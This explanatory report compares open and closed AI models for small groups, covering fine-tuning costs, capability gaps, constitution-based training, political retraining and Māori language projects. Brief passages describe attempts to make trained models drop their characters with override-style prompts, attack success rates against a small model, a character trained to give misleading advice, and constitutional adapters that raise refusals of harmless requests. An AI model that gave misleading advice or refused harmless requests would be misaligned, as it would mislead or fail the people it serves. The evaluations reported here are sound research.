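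A small charity would therefore not run its own model to save money, but it might do so to keep records of its clients' debts and addresses in the office, or to protect itself from a provider's decisions. The price of Gemini 3.7 Flash will double on January 1, 2027, when the introductory offer ends. Hosted open models can become more expensive too. According to Mozilla, the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026. Over the longer term, though, prices have fallen. Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest model of roughly GPT-4's ability fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months.

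### Which closed models can customers still fine-tune?

A charity that prefers to tune a closed model has fewer choices than it used to. OpenAI is phasing out its tuning service, and on July 2, 2026 it stopped accepting jobs even from existing customers who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.

Google still sells fine-tuning, but only on its platform for businesses. According to a reply in the Google forum thread *Gemini API fine-tuning disabled?*, Google stopped offering it through the Gemini API, its simpler product for developers, in May 2025, when it retired the last tunable model there. In late 2025, Google Cloud listed Gemini 2.5 and 2.0 models as tunable on the business platform. The platform trains an adapter and accepts up to 10 million text examples, far more than a small group is likely to have.

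A provider may also schedule a model's shutdown before customers can tune its replacement. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, another forum thread, a business with tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro said that Google planned to shut that model down in June 2026 but offered no tuning for any Gemini 3 model. By August, Google's price list included tuned Gemini 3 models at 1.5 times the price of the untuned ones, whereas tuned Gemini 2.5 models had cost the same as untuned ones.

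The training itself is cheap here too. Google charges for the number of tokens in the dataset multiplied by the number of passes. Its price list gives $0.003 per million tokens for training the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. That should probably be per thousand, since the listed price would make training 50 times cheaper than having the model read the same text. At $0.003 per thousand tokens, the charity's training run would cost $13.50.

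With any closed provider, including Anthropic, the charity would have to train and test again when the provider retired the base model, though it could reuse its checked answers. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but it gave GPT-4.1 customers only three months.

### How far do downloadable models trail closed ones?

Open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models in 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026 the best open model has been 8 points behind the best closed one on average, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch put the gap at three months and 7 points, so open models have not been catching up on this measure.

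Such a lag is the number of months between a closed model first reaching a given score and the release of an open model that matches it. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated this lag with another composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. A lag can therefore be short even when the gap in ability is wide, if closed models are improving quickly.

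Mozilla reached a similar figure, about 4.4 months, from the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. It used a simplified version of the original method. Its snapshot of the Artificial Analysis index on September 1, 2026 was more favourable to open models, with the best of them three points behind the leader at 60% of the price. But the gap changes with every major release, so a result from any single date can be misleading.

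The gap also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind closed ones at understanding photographs of furniture assembly, and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Mozilla found open models level with closed ones at building websites but well behind in two areas that matter to an advice charity. The first is professional work that experts grade, where Claude Fable 5 led the open model Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. That lead means graders would prefer Claude Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. The second is finding several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens, which Gemini 3.1 Pro did 89% of the time, compared with 41% for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

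A four-month lag matters little if last year's closed model would have been good enough for the job. Many small groups want help with letters, summaries and routine questions. For them, the size of the model is usually a bigger obstacle than the lag.

### Why a small group cannot run the best open model

A model has to fit in memory to run. A model with a trillion weights, about the size of the largest open models, takes up 500 GB even at 4 bits per weight. That would nearly fill a server with eight 80 GB data-centre cards. A graphics card with 24 GB can hold at most 48 billion weights at 4 bits, and fewer in practice because processing text also takes memory.

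In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server scored ten index points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics card scored 23 below. The best open model was only three points behind the closed leader, so most of the loss on a single card comes from the model's size.

Epoch's scores show a similar pattern. In April 2026 Kimi K2.6, then the strongest open model on its list, scored 151.6, about 8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4), which was released the same week. In February Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a smaller open model with 35 billion weights, scored 144.9, about 12 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6). Each score has an uncertainty of several points, so these gaps are approximate.

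A design called mixture of experts makes many recent models faster and saves electricity. These models divide many of their weights into groups, or "experts", and use only a few of the groups for each token. Gpt-oss-120b, for example, has about 120 billion weights but uses fewer than 20 billion of them for each token. The computer still has to store all the weights, which take up about 60 GB at 4 bits, so the model fits on the 128 GB Apple desktop but not on an ordinary laptop.

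Small models improve quickly. Epoch found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. Qwen 3.5 Flash similarly scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, a leading closed model released six months earlier. A group that buys one good card can therefore expect better models to run on it each year, but it will have to repeat its training and testing to benefit from them.

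### How many questions can a local model answer?

*Intelligence per Watt* is the largest study of what people can do with models on their own machines. Saad-Falcon and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI, a company that hosts open models, collected more than a million questions. Half a million were prompts that people typed into ChatGPT, and another half a million were reasoning problems, many in science and mathematics. The rest came from two multiple-choice tests, one at graduate level. The researchers put the questions to more than 20 "local" models, defined as those that use at most 20 billion weights at a time.

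The paper's headline result is that local models could answer 88.7% of the questions, counting a question as answered if any one of the models got it right. To match that figure, a user would have to know in advance which model to ask. With so many models, some right answers will also be lucky. One of the tests offers ten options per question, and 20 models guessing at random would together answer 88% of it by this measure. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, answered about 71% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-8B, which is small enough for many laptops, answered 57.5% correctly.

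The standard for the ChatGPT prompts was also fairly low. Another AI model compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, the best open model in a public ranking in August 2025, and counted a tie as a success. A high score on these prompts therefore means that a small open model did about as well as a large open one, but not that it matched a leading closed model.

Results varied with the type of question. For legal services, gpt-oss-120b won or tied on 87.1% of the ChatGPT prompts but got 43.6% of the graduate-level questions right. For community and social services, the figures were 87.4% and 45.5%. An advice charity could reasonably expect the model to help draft letters and explain common terms, but an adviser would have to check any answer on a difficult point of law.

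The study's title refers to a measure of efficiency, the share of questions a model answers correctly divided by the average power it uses:

intelligence per watt = accuracy / power

In 2023 the best local model answered 23.2% of the questions on a workstation card that drew about 293 watts. In 2025 gpt-oss-120b answered 71.3% on the Apple desktop at about 171 watts. Accuracy tripled while power fell by about 40%, so intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold. Data-centre cards running the same models still delivered at least 1.4 times as much intelligence per watt as the desktop, and they finished sooner.

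The researchers also simulated a mixed system, in which a program called a router sends easy questions to local models and hard ones to a large model in a data centre. With a router that was 80% accurate, the system cost 59% less than sending everything to the large model. The charity would save little money, because its bill is already small, and the hard questions, which may well contain the most sensitive details, would go to the data centre.

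Most of the study concerns single questions that contain everything the model needs, so the main results do not measure how well a model asks for missing information. An adviser often has to do this, for example when somebody asks about an eviction but leaves out the date on the notice or the type of tenancy. The main results also exclude long documents, prompts in languages other than English and tasks in which a model uses other software.

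Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran a smaller test of multi-step tasks. On 165 tasks for a general assistant with access to tools, MiniMax-M2.5, the best open model they tried, succeeded 14.2% of the time on the Apple desktop and 16.4% on a server with eight data-centre cards. On 80 tasks done by typing commands, it scored 37.5% and 39.7%. The desktop was therefore only slightly less accurate than the server, but about 11 times slower. The test included only open models, so it does not measure how far they trail closed ones on these tasks. The models in the main study date from October 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

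### Why fewer open models reach production

A model can do well in tests but never get into regular use. Mozilla and the research company SlashData surveyed software developers in 2026 and found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed models, and half used both. But open models reached production, meaning real use and not just experiments, 12 percentage points less often. The survey's charts are each based on between 954 and 1,411 developers.

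The 1,411 who answered a question about obstacles could name more than one:

- 27% named the cost of computing or infrastructure.
- 26% named security, privacy or legal compliance.
- 24% named maintenance and updates.
- 23% named the difficulty of deploying, hosting or scaling a model.
- 22% named a lack of specialised support.
- 18% named the difficulty of fine-tuning.
- 17% said that the models did not perform well enough.

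Mozilla concludes that the 12-point gap comes from poor tools, not weak models. Performance ranks low on the list, which supports this, but cost ranks first, which seems to contradict it. Mozilla responds that developers who had given up on open models named cost about as often as those who still used them, but named operational problems more often. It adds that large companies are better than small ones at getting closed models into production but no better with open ones, which suggests that a bigger budget does not solve the problem.

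Another possible explanation is that open models attract more experiments that nobody meant to put into production, because anyone can download one and try it for an evening. That would lower their rate of reaching production even if the tools were excellent. Mozilla also promotes open technology, so it has an interest in blaming the tools rather than the models.

The respondents were developers. An advice charity may not employ one, so it would probably find maintenance and hosting harder than they did. It could pay a company to host its tuned model, as long as it kept its own copy of the weights and the checked answers.

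## Can a group train its own standards into a model?

A group that wants a model to meet its own standards must first agree on them, and someone must then get a model to follow them. Several groups have used voting software to reach agreement. Training a model on the agreed standards changes its answers, but researchers have seldom checked whether the model follows each rule. Some of the upstream developer's choices can also remain after training.

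### Agreeing on principles

In AI development, a constitution is a written list of principles for a model. A tenants' association could have its committee write one, or let every member propose statements and vote on them in Polis, an online voting tool. One member might propose that the model ask for the date on an eviction notice before it gives advice. The others would then click "agree", "disagree" or "pass".

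If the association simply counted votes, its largest faction could win every time. A score called group-aware consensus (GAC) is meant to prevent this. A program first places members on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, so that people who vote alike are close together, and divides the map into camps. It then multiplies the camps' agreement rates. For a statement s and G camps,

GAC(s) = P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × P_G(s)

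where P₁(s) is the estimated probability that a random member of camp 1 agrees with s, and so on. Suppose one camp has 80% of the association's members and the other has 20%.

| Agreement in the large camp | Agreement in the small camp | Share of all votes | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 80% | 0.19 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| 30% | 95% | 43% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 85% | 89% | 0.77 |

In a simple vote, the statement with 95% support in the large camp and 20% in the small one beats the statement with 70% in both. GAC reverses the order because its formula ignores camp size, so the small camp can block a statement as easily as the large one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that choosing principles by vote is still a kind of majority rule. This is only partly true of GAC. The majority cannot impose a rule that the minority rejects, but the minority also needs the majority's support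 to pass a rule of its own, as the third row illustrates.

The score also depends on how the program divides members into camps. A statement with 85% support everywhere scores 0.72 with two camps and 0.61 with three. If the program treated all members as one camp, the statement with 95% support in the large camp and 20% in the small one would score 0.80 and come second in the table. In an association of 25 people, the small camp might have five members, so one changed vote would move its agreement rate by 20 points. A group that small would do better to discuss the close results than to rely on the score.

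GAC leaves out whatever the camps disagree about. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) suggests recording disagreements instead. The proposal is for national models, with Denmark as the example, and marks each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision includes the minority's wording alongside the majority's, but only if the dispute is about values, has survived informed discussion and divides whole constituencies. The model might then present both positions, use the majority's by default or pass the question to a person. In the paper's simulation of the drafting process, the constitution stayed stable with half the citizens acting in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the drafting committee acted in good faith. Real members might behave quite differently from simulated ones.

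A group can also start from a document its members already accept, such as its statutes or a professional code. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss public model, aligned it with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026).

### Turning principles into training data

Anthropic introduced a training method called Constitutional AI in December 2022 and used it on a model with about 52 billion weights. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated it on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, a size that many groups could run. The method has six steps:

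1. The trainer asks the model questions that are likely to draw bad answers. One of Zhang's questions was which bank robbers had been most effective and got away with it. The model replied with a list that began with John Dillinger.
2. A program picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its own answer. The model noted that the question's phrase "most effective bank robbers" hinted at admiration for criminals.
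3. The program asks the model to rewrite the answer. The new version stressed the harm that robbery does.
4. The trainer fine-tunes the model on the questions and the rewritten answers. Zhang used 10,000 examples.
5. The tuned model answers each question twice, and a second model picks the answer that better fits a principle. Zhang used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge and dropped the 3% of pairs on which it had no clear preference.
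6. The trainer runs preference training on the preferred and rejected answers. Zhang used DPO on 5,000 pairs.

People write only the principles, about ten in Zhang's description, and models produce and judge the answers. This could save an advice charity much of the 500 hours that its advisers would otherwise spend checking examples. But the judging model reflects its own developer's training, so a group that uses GPT-4o to avoid Meta's idea of a harmful answer will partly adopt OpenAI's.

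The training questions matter as much as the principles. To train the model to ask for the date on an eviction notice, the tenants' association would need questions from tenants who leave the date out, because a question about bank robbers gives the model no practice in asking for it.

### What happened when 1,002 Americans wrote a constitution?

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, combined public voting with this training method in 2023. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They believe it produced the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

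The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter attracted junk responses. Each participant saw statements in Polis, starting with 21 that the researchers had written as examples, and had to vote on at least 30 before adding any. Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and demands that no constitution could meet, such as requiring the AI to report illegal activity, which left 275 statements. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, so a typical person judged only one statement in seven.

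The program found two camps. The median statement had a GAC of 0.70, the best had 0.96 and the worst had 0.04. To decide how many to keep, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with equal support in both camps needed 85% in each to pass. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

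About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight than Anthropic on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It more often described what it wanted than what it wanted to avoid. It also asked for the response with "the least jealousy towards humans".

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The table compares the models. The last two rows are Elo scores based on the choices of people who talked to two models at once and picked the better reply.

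| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The model with the public's constitution therefore showed no measurable loss in knowledge or helpfulness. Raters slightly favoured the model with Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness, but its 22-point lead means they would pick it only about 53% of the time. (The original table labels this row "harmfulness", although higher scores are better according to the text.) The model with the public's constitution gave less stereotyped answers in all nine categories of a bias test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

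On opinion surveys, however, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. That would fit the constitution, since people who ask for an impartial model aren't asking it to share their politics. It was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

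These results show that the constitution changed the model, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed it. When they asked the models about principles found only in the public's constitution, the model trained on it tended to give answers that agreed with those principles, but a model can give such answers and still violate the principles in other responses. The researchers also used the same harmful prompts to train both models, and acknowledge that prompts written for the public's principles might have worked better. They did not tell the model what to do when two principles conflict.

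The participants' agreement may also have been easier to reach than it looks. The researchers, who hope public input could bridge partisan divides, measured how evenly each statement divided voters on a scale from 0 (unanimous) to 1 (an even split). The median was 0.25. But many of the winning statements were calls for honesty, respect or helpfulness, which few people would vote against, and the participants never had to discuss what those words mean in a difficult case.

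*C3AI* (2025) tests how far a trained model follows specific principles in its constitution, which it says earlier work had not investigated. It also builds an effective constitution from only 15 of 58 candidate principles. A list that short would make it easier for a small group to run its own check. With 20 test questions for each of 15 rules, members would have 300 answers to mark, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes per answer. Twenty questions per rule are enough to show that the model ignores a rule, but too few to detect a small improvement.

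### Community Models, and why people stopped using them

CIP later built a free, open-source framework so that any group could do something similar with an open model. CIP's *Community Models* describes how it works. Members propose and vote on principles in Polis, and GAC selects the ones that every camp supports. But the framework does not train the model. Instead, the model compares each question with the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it.

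The group can therefore amend its constitution and see the effect in the next answer, but every question takes more computing. If each of the four stages cost as much as an ordinary answer, the advice charity's yearly bill for Google's Pro model would rise from $150 to $600, which is still small compared with the cost of its staff time.

Bell, Zhang and Haque (2026) used a similar cycle of drafting, criticism and revision in *Reflect*. They report that models followed the given principles significantly better, including principles far from those in their original training, without losing accuracy in factual reasoning. The revised answers can also become training examples, so a group could start by checking answers this way and train the model later if the extra computing for checks became a burden.

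CIP tried its framework with several communities and describes three:

- Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy wanted a model that knew Sinhala and Tamil as well as English and could explain policy with local examples.
- Nigerian digital influencers wanted help with the ethics of privacy, misinformation and religion, and they wanted local solutions before outside ones.
- The Second Life Project, for people returning from long prison sentences, wanted a model that would always suggest contacting a lawyer before a parole officer. Therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what their clients tell them, so ordinary advice to talk to someone may put a former prisoner at risk.

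All three groups finished their constitutions and got a working model, but CIP reports, without giving usage figures, that their members often didn't use the models much. It suggests several reasons. Most people use chatbots alone, and they can usually get what they want from ChatGPT by asking. Members also found it easier to agree that a model should "be fair" than to say where existing models fell short. CIP now thinks that shared constitutions suit systems that individuals cannot adjust, such as a school district's tutoring software or a hospital's triage system.

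CIP had an incentive to present its own project as a success, so its account of the low use is credible. The constitutions may still have been useful. The advice about parole officers, for example, is specific, and CIP doubts that an outside panel of experts would have thought of it. A group might get more use out of its model by first asking members for cases like this that ChatGPT gets wrong.

### How well does it work on small open models?

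In Zhang's experiment, constitutional training made the model less likely to give harmful answers but worse at ordinary conversation. Attempts to draw out a harmful answer succeeded 71% of the time before the training and 42% afterwards. The model's conversation score fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of the drop came in the second turn of a conversation, where the score fell by 19%, compared with 3% in the first. This matters to an advice charity because many of its clients will ask a follow-up question.

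The trained model also sometimes got stuck at the end of an answer, repeatedly thanking the user and wishing them a great day. Zhang traced this to the rewritten answers, many of which contained repeated emojis that the model had learned to imitate. Zhang concludes that small models may be too weak to improve themselves in this way. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one model trained on uncleaned data. Someone who read a few dozen of the rewritten answers before training would probably have noticed the emojis.

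In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used a larger model to produce good examples for training a small one. The small models were versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with between 4 and 8 billion weights. The researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, such as "loving", "sarcastic" and "flourishing" (a frank adviser concerned with the good of humanity). The larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given the constitution and answered a set of questions in character, while the small model answered the same questions without it. The researchers then trained an adapter with DPO, using the larger model's answers as preferred and the small model's as rejected. Finally, they fine-tuned the small model on 10,000 reflections it had written on its own character and 2,000 conversations it had generated with itself.

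Maiya and colleagues then tried to make the models drop their characters, for example by telling them to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. The trained models stayed in character more reliably than models that had only written instructions, which often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. In another test, the researchers inserted an answer from the original model into the conversation and asked the trained model to continue. A classifier scored how well the reply matched the intended character, where 1 is perfect. Llama scored 0.79 after the DPO stage alone and 0.95 after the full training, and Qwen rose from 0.66 to 0.86.

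The training also made different models more alike. The researchers ranked about 150 traits by how much each of three models preferred to display them. The average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the "loving" constitution. At least in tone, then, training on a page of principles can remove much of the difference between developers' models.

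The paper reports little or no loss of ability except with a deliberately malicious character, but its figures also show losses with the "flourishing" constitution. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with that constitution, even though the character is supposed to tell hard truths. Qwen gained more than 10 points on a test of common-sense reasoning, so the training did not make it worse at everything. Llama lost between one and three points on all five tests with the same constitution, though some of those losses are within the margin of error.

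Most of the evidence also concerns how the models speak. When the researchers asked where to buy steroids, every version of Llama they quote declined, each in a different tone. Training can change the substance of answers too. Llama's score on general knowledge fell from 67.4% to 53.9% after it was trained as the malicious character, whose constitution included giving misleading advice. AI models did much of the judging in this study, and Maiya and colleagues say human raters would strengthen the findings.

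Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, offer a way to adjust the strength of such training afterwards. They trained adapters on generated text that was consistent with a constitution and contained no harmful requests. Models with these adapters were harder to trick than models given written instructions, particularly in long conversations. The user can adjust the adapter's strength while the model is running, but a stronger setting makes the model refuse harmless requests more often. A group could find an acceptable balance without retraining the model.

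### Political retraining: RightWingGPT and Dobby

In early 2023 David Rozado, a data scientist in New Zealand, fine-tuned an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family to give right-leaning answers. He called it RightWingGPT and put the computing cost at under $300. On political questionnaires, ChatGPT scored left of centre at the time and his model scored on the right. One person could therefore change a model's politics cheaply, even without access to its weights. But the questionnaires consist of direct questions, so they do not measure whether the model would keep giving right-leaning answers in a long argument or in another language.

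Sentient, an organisation that combines AI with cryptocurrency technology, tuned a pair of Llama models called Dobby to favour personal freedom, libertarian values and cryptocurrency. Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath (2025), who work for Sentient, make the stronger claim in *Training AI to be Loyal* that Dobby remains "steadfast" when users try to talk it out of these views, for instance by telling it to pretend that it has lost its savings and to explain why Bitcoin is a scam. They give no measurements to support this.

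They concede that existing defences have had little success in stopping people who have the weights from retraining the model, and propose a financial deterrent instead. A company that wants to host the model signs an agreement and puts down a deposit. Sentient hides thousands of secret question-and-answer pairs in the weights, so that testers can recognise the model behind a chatbot and take the deposit if its values have changed. This would work only on hosts who sign up. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose many authors include Viswanath, finds that decentralised governance has no real adoption yet in mainstream AI.

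Sentient also plans to weight members' opinions by their financial stake. With GAC, by contrast, a member's wealth makes no difference.

### Do the upstream developer's values come back?

R1 1776 is the best-known attempt to remove the original developer's political line from a model. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China, avoids questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests or repeats the Chinese government's position. Perplexity, a US AI search company, released a retrained version in February 2025 and named it after the year of American independence.

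The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes how Perplexity retrained the model. The company's experts identified about 300 censored topics. It then built a program to detect questions on these topics in several languages, and used it to collect 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored answers. Perplexity trained the model on better answers, which it found hard to obtain. It has not disclosed where these answers came from, so outsiders cannot tell how balanced they are.

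The change was obvious in individual answers. eWeek reports that when researchers asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 restated China's claim to the island and gave no financial forecast. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis that included possible Chinese retaliation. On its *R1 1776* page, Perplexity calls its own model "unbiased" and says it tested the model itself, using human reviewers and AI judges on more than 1,000 sensitive examples.

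*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), which independently tested a version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights, found that compressing the model could bring the censorship back. The model refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics when compressed to 8 bits per weight, but none at 16 bits. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid service was running the compressed version, although the company had evaluated the uncompressed one during development. Perhaps the retraining had only barely overcome the refusals, and rounding the weights was enough to restore them. Small groups nearly always compress their models, so they need to test the compressed file that members will use.

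A developer's line can be embedded more deeply in some models than in others. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts for which R1 tends to censor its answers. V3 censored its answers to 13.4% of them. Because the researchers had selected the prompts for R1, the test exaggerates the difference between the models, but the result still suggests that much of R1's censorship came from its later training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship is not a permanent part of the model, but also not a separate layer that can be removed to reveal a neutral model underneath.

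Removing a model's refusals does not remove its bias, either. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) studied models that people had altered to stop them refusing to answer, including a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The altered models' answers about Taiwan still varied depending on whether the question was in mainland China's Simplified characters or Taiwan's Traditional ones. The altered Qwen did switch scripts less often. Of 81 questions written in Traditional characters, the original Qwen answered 42 in Simplified characters and the altered version answered 12.

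The same study asked both versions of another model, Bolt, in Chinese whether they supported Taiwanese independence. In 8 of 12 cases, the model replied only that it was a language model trained by Nvidia researchers. This never happened in English. These alterations only stopped the models from refusing, whereas Perplexity's training taught new answers, so the study provides little evidence about how long trained values last. It does show how a group that tests its model in one language can miss a problem in another.

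## Who has done it, and what do they still depend on?

Small groups have built working models of their own, mostly for narrow jobs such as transcribing one language or drawing in one style. They choose the training examples and decide when a version is good enough. But nearly all of them use weights, software or computing that a much larger organisation gave away or paid for, and some of that support could end.

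### Te Hiku Media's speech models

Te Hiku Media is a Māori radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand. It is a charity that belongs to five iwi, or tribes, according to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024). The station has archived its broadcasts since 1990 and has used the recordings to train a model that turns spoken Māori into text. It also asked the public to read phrases aloud. More than 2,500 people signed up in ten days, and their recordings produced over 300 hours of labelled speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

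The usual measure for such a model is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rate fell from 27% to 10% over several versions. Meanwhile, the station moved from Mozilla's DeepSpeech software to Nvidia's version of a newer design called Conformer, and its training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, so the figures don't show how much each change helped. The station's staff compiled the test sentences themselves, so the 10% may not be comparable with results on other tests.

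The station's process for approving a new version is more unusual. Two or three language specialists and three or four engineers review it together, and the station doesn't use it until the specialists are satisfied. One version had a lower error rate than its predecessor and mostly kept transcribing when a second speaker took over, which the predecessor had often failed to do. But the specialists noticed that it no longer handled part of the local dialect reliably. Native speakers in the region often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", although the spelling stays the same. Earlier versions had handled this, but the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua* (forward) as "haka mua", which makes no sense. The word error rate counts that as one wrong word and one extra word, and gives them the same weight as any other two errors.

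The specialists held the version back. They would have accepted a second fault, a confusion between the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because either word gave a grammatical sentence. The team suspected that 930 hours of English recordings, added to make the model bilingual, had strengthened the link between the "h" sound and the letter "h". It added about 90 hours of regionally varied speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. This fixed the "h" fault and lowered the error rate further. The experiment with the American public's constitution had no step at which people who knew the standard well could stop a release.

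The station offers its tools to outsiders through an online service called Papa Reo. The service's licence covers the data, the models derived from it and the tools built on both, and grants access only to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. It forbids surveillance, tracking and the building of Māori language collections, according to Kukutai (2024). Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga's *Paetukutuku Webinar Series* (2023) describes the station as the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings. The station does not claim to own them.

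These terms are more like a closed provider's than an open-source licence's, and Te Hiku can enforce them as a closed provider does, by cutting off users who break them. It has kept control for its community by restricting who can have the file.

### A dialect voice, a cartoon model and a Japanese firm

Kingsley Eng, a master's student at the University of Waikato supervised by Te Taka Keegan, built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori. A local language expert read roughly 2,200 sentences aloud. Eng tried three open-source designs and chose Piper, which runs offline. Developers typically want hundreds of hours of recordings for such a voice, but Eng used fewer than eight hours of good ones, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

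*University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led 'sovereign AI'* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) reports Keegan saying that even people close to the speaker struggled to tell the AI voice from hers. This is Keegan's impression of a project he supervises, and the voice was still in testing at the time. He wants Māori to keep control of such technology and sees the model as a template that other iwi could adapt. The project nevertheless gained momentum from an unsolicited Google award, which he could spend as he chose.

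Hobbyists who generate images work on a similar scale. A typical hobbyist collects a few dozen images of a character or drawing style, captions each one and trains a LoRA adapter on a gaming graphics card in an hour or two. They then judge the results by eye and may upload the adapter to Civitai, where anyone can combine it with others.

Some go further and retrain the base model. A developer known as AstraliteHeart made Pony Diffusion V6, a model for cartoon characters, by retraining Stability AI's Stable Diffusion XL on about 2.6 million pictures. It became so popular that other hobbyists made adapters specifically for it. When Stability AI attached stricter terms to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in 2024, AstraliteHeart chose a different company's model, AuraFlow, for the next version. The old adapters did not fit AuraFlow because its matrices have different dimensions.

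Hobbyists depend on model-sharing hubs as well as base models. In May 2025 Civitai lost its card-payment processor in a dispute over explicit content. It also removed models that depict real people that month. Users who had saved copies kept them, but newcomers could no longer find those models there.

Small firms can work with much larger models if somebody else pays for the computing. Leonard Lin and Adam Lensenmayer of Shisa.AI, a small company in Tokyo, retrained the 405-billion-weight Llama for Japanese. A cloud company and a Japanese government programme supplied the chips. In Shisa.AI's own tests, the model did better in Japanese than GPT-4. The company published the weights.

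### Tools for groups without engineers

All these projects had at least one person who could train a model. Some organisations, such as an advice charity, may have nobody who can, and Mozilla is building a package for them with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Mozilla has put in $5 million to start the project, and Hypertec, a Canadian hardware company, has committed another $1 million for the first year. The Canadian government has announced its support.

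The project has two parts. The first is an open standard that defines how the pieces of an AI system connect, so that a user can replace any piece with a better one. The second is a working system, with access controls, that an organisation can install on its own machines. Mozilla gives the example of a small manufacturer whose staff could search its manuals and old project files, draft reports and write code without sending anything outside the company. Mozilla and Mila expect to publish the first working versions for businesses, governments and public-interest groups within six months, and hope to have "solved this problem outright" within two years.

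Mozilla says that only 53% of teams ever get an open model into production, so the project addresses a real obstacle. But its example needs only retrieval and written instructions. A group that wanted to train its own standards into a model would still have to do that work. The package also runs models made by others. The standard would be its main contribution to independence, if it lets a group replace one supplier's model with another's in an afternoon.

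AI Potluck's *AI built and owned by the public* describes a similar effort to build a complete, easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source components. AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* introduces version 0.2 of an alpha (early test) release, with the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules."

### Millions of models from a few ancestors

The projects above differ in how much they took from outside.

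| Project | Who decides | Who holds the weights | What came from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media | The station's language specialists and engineers | The station | Nvidia's speech-recognition software |
| Waikato voice | A student and a supervisor, with Māori language experts | The team | Piper and other open-source software, and Google's money |
| Pony Diffusion V6 | Its developer | Anyone who downloads them | Stability AI's base model |
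| Shisa.AI's Japanese model | The firm | Anyone who downloads them | Meta's base model and donated computing |

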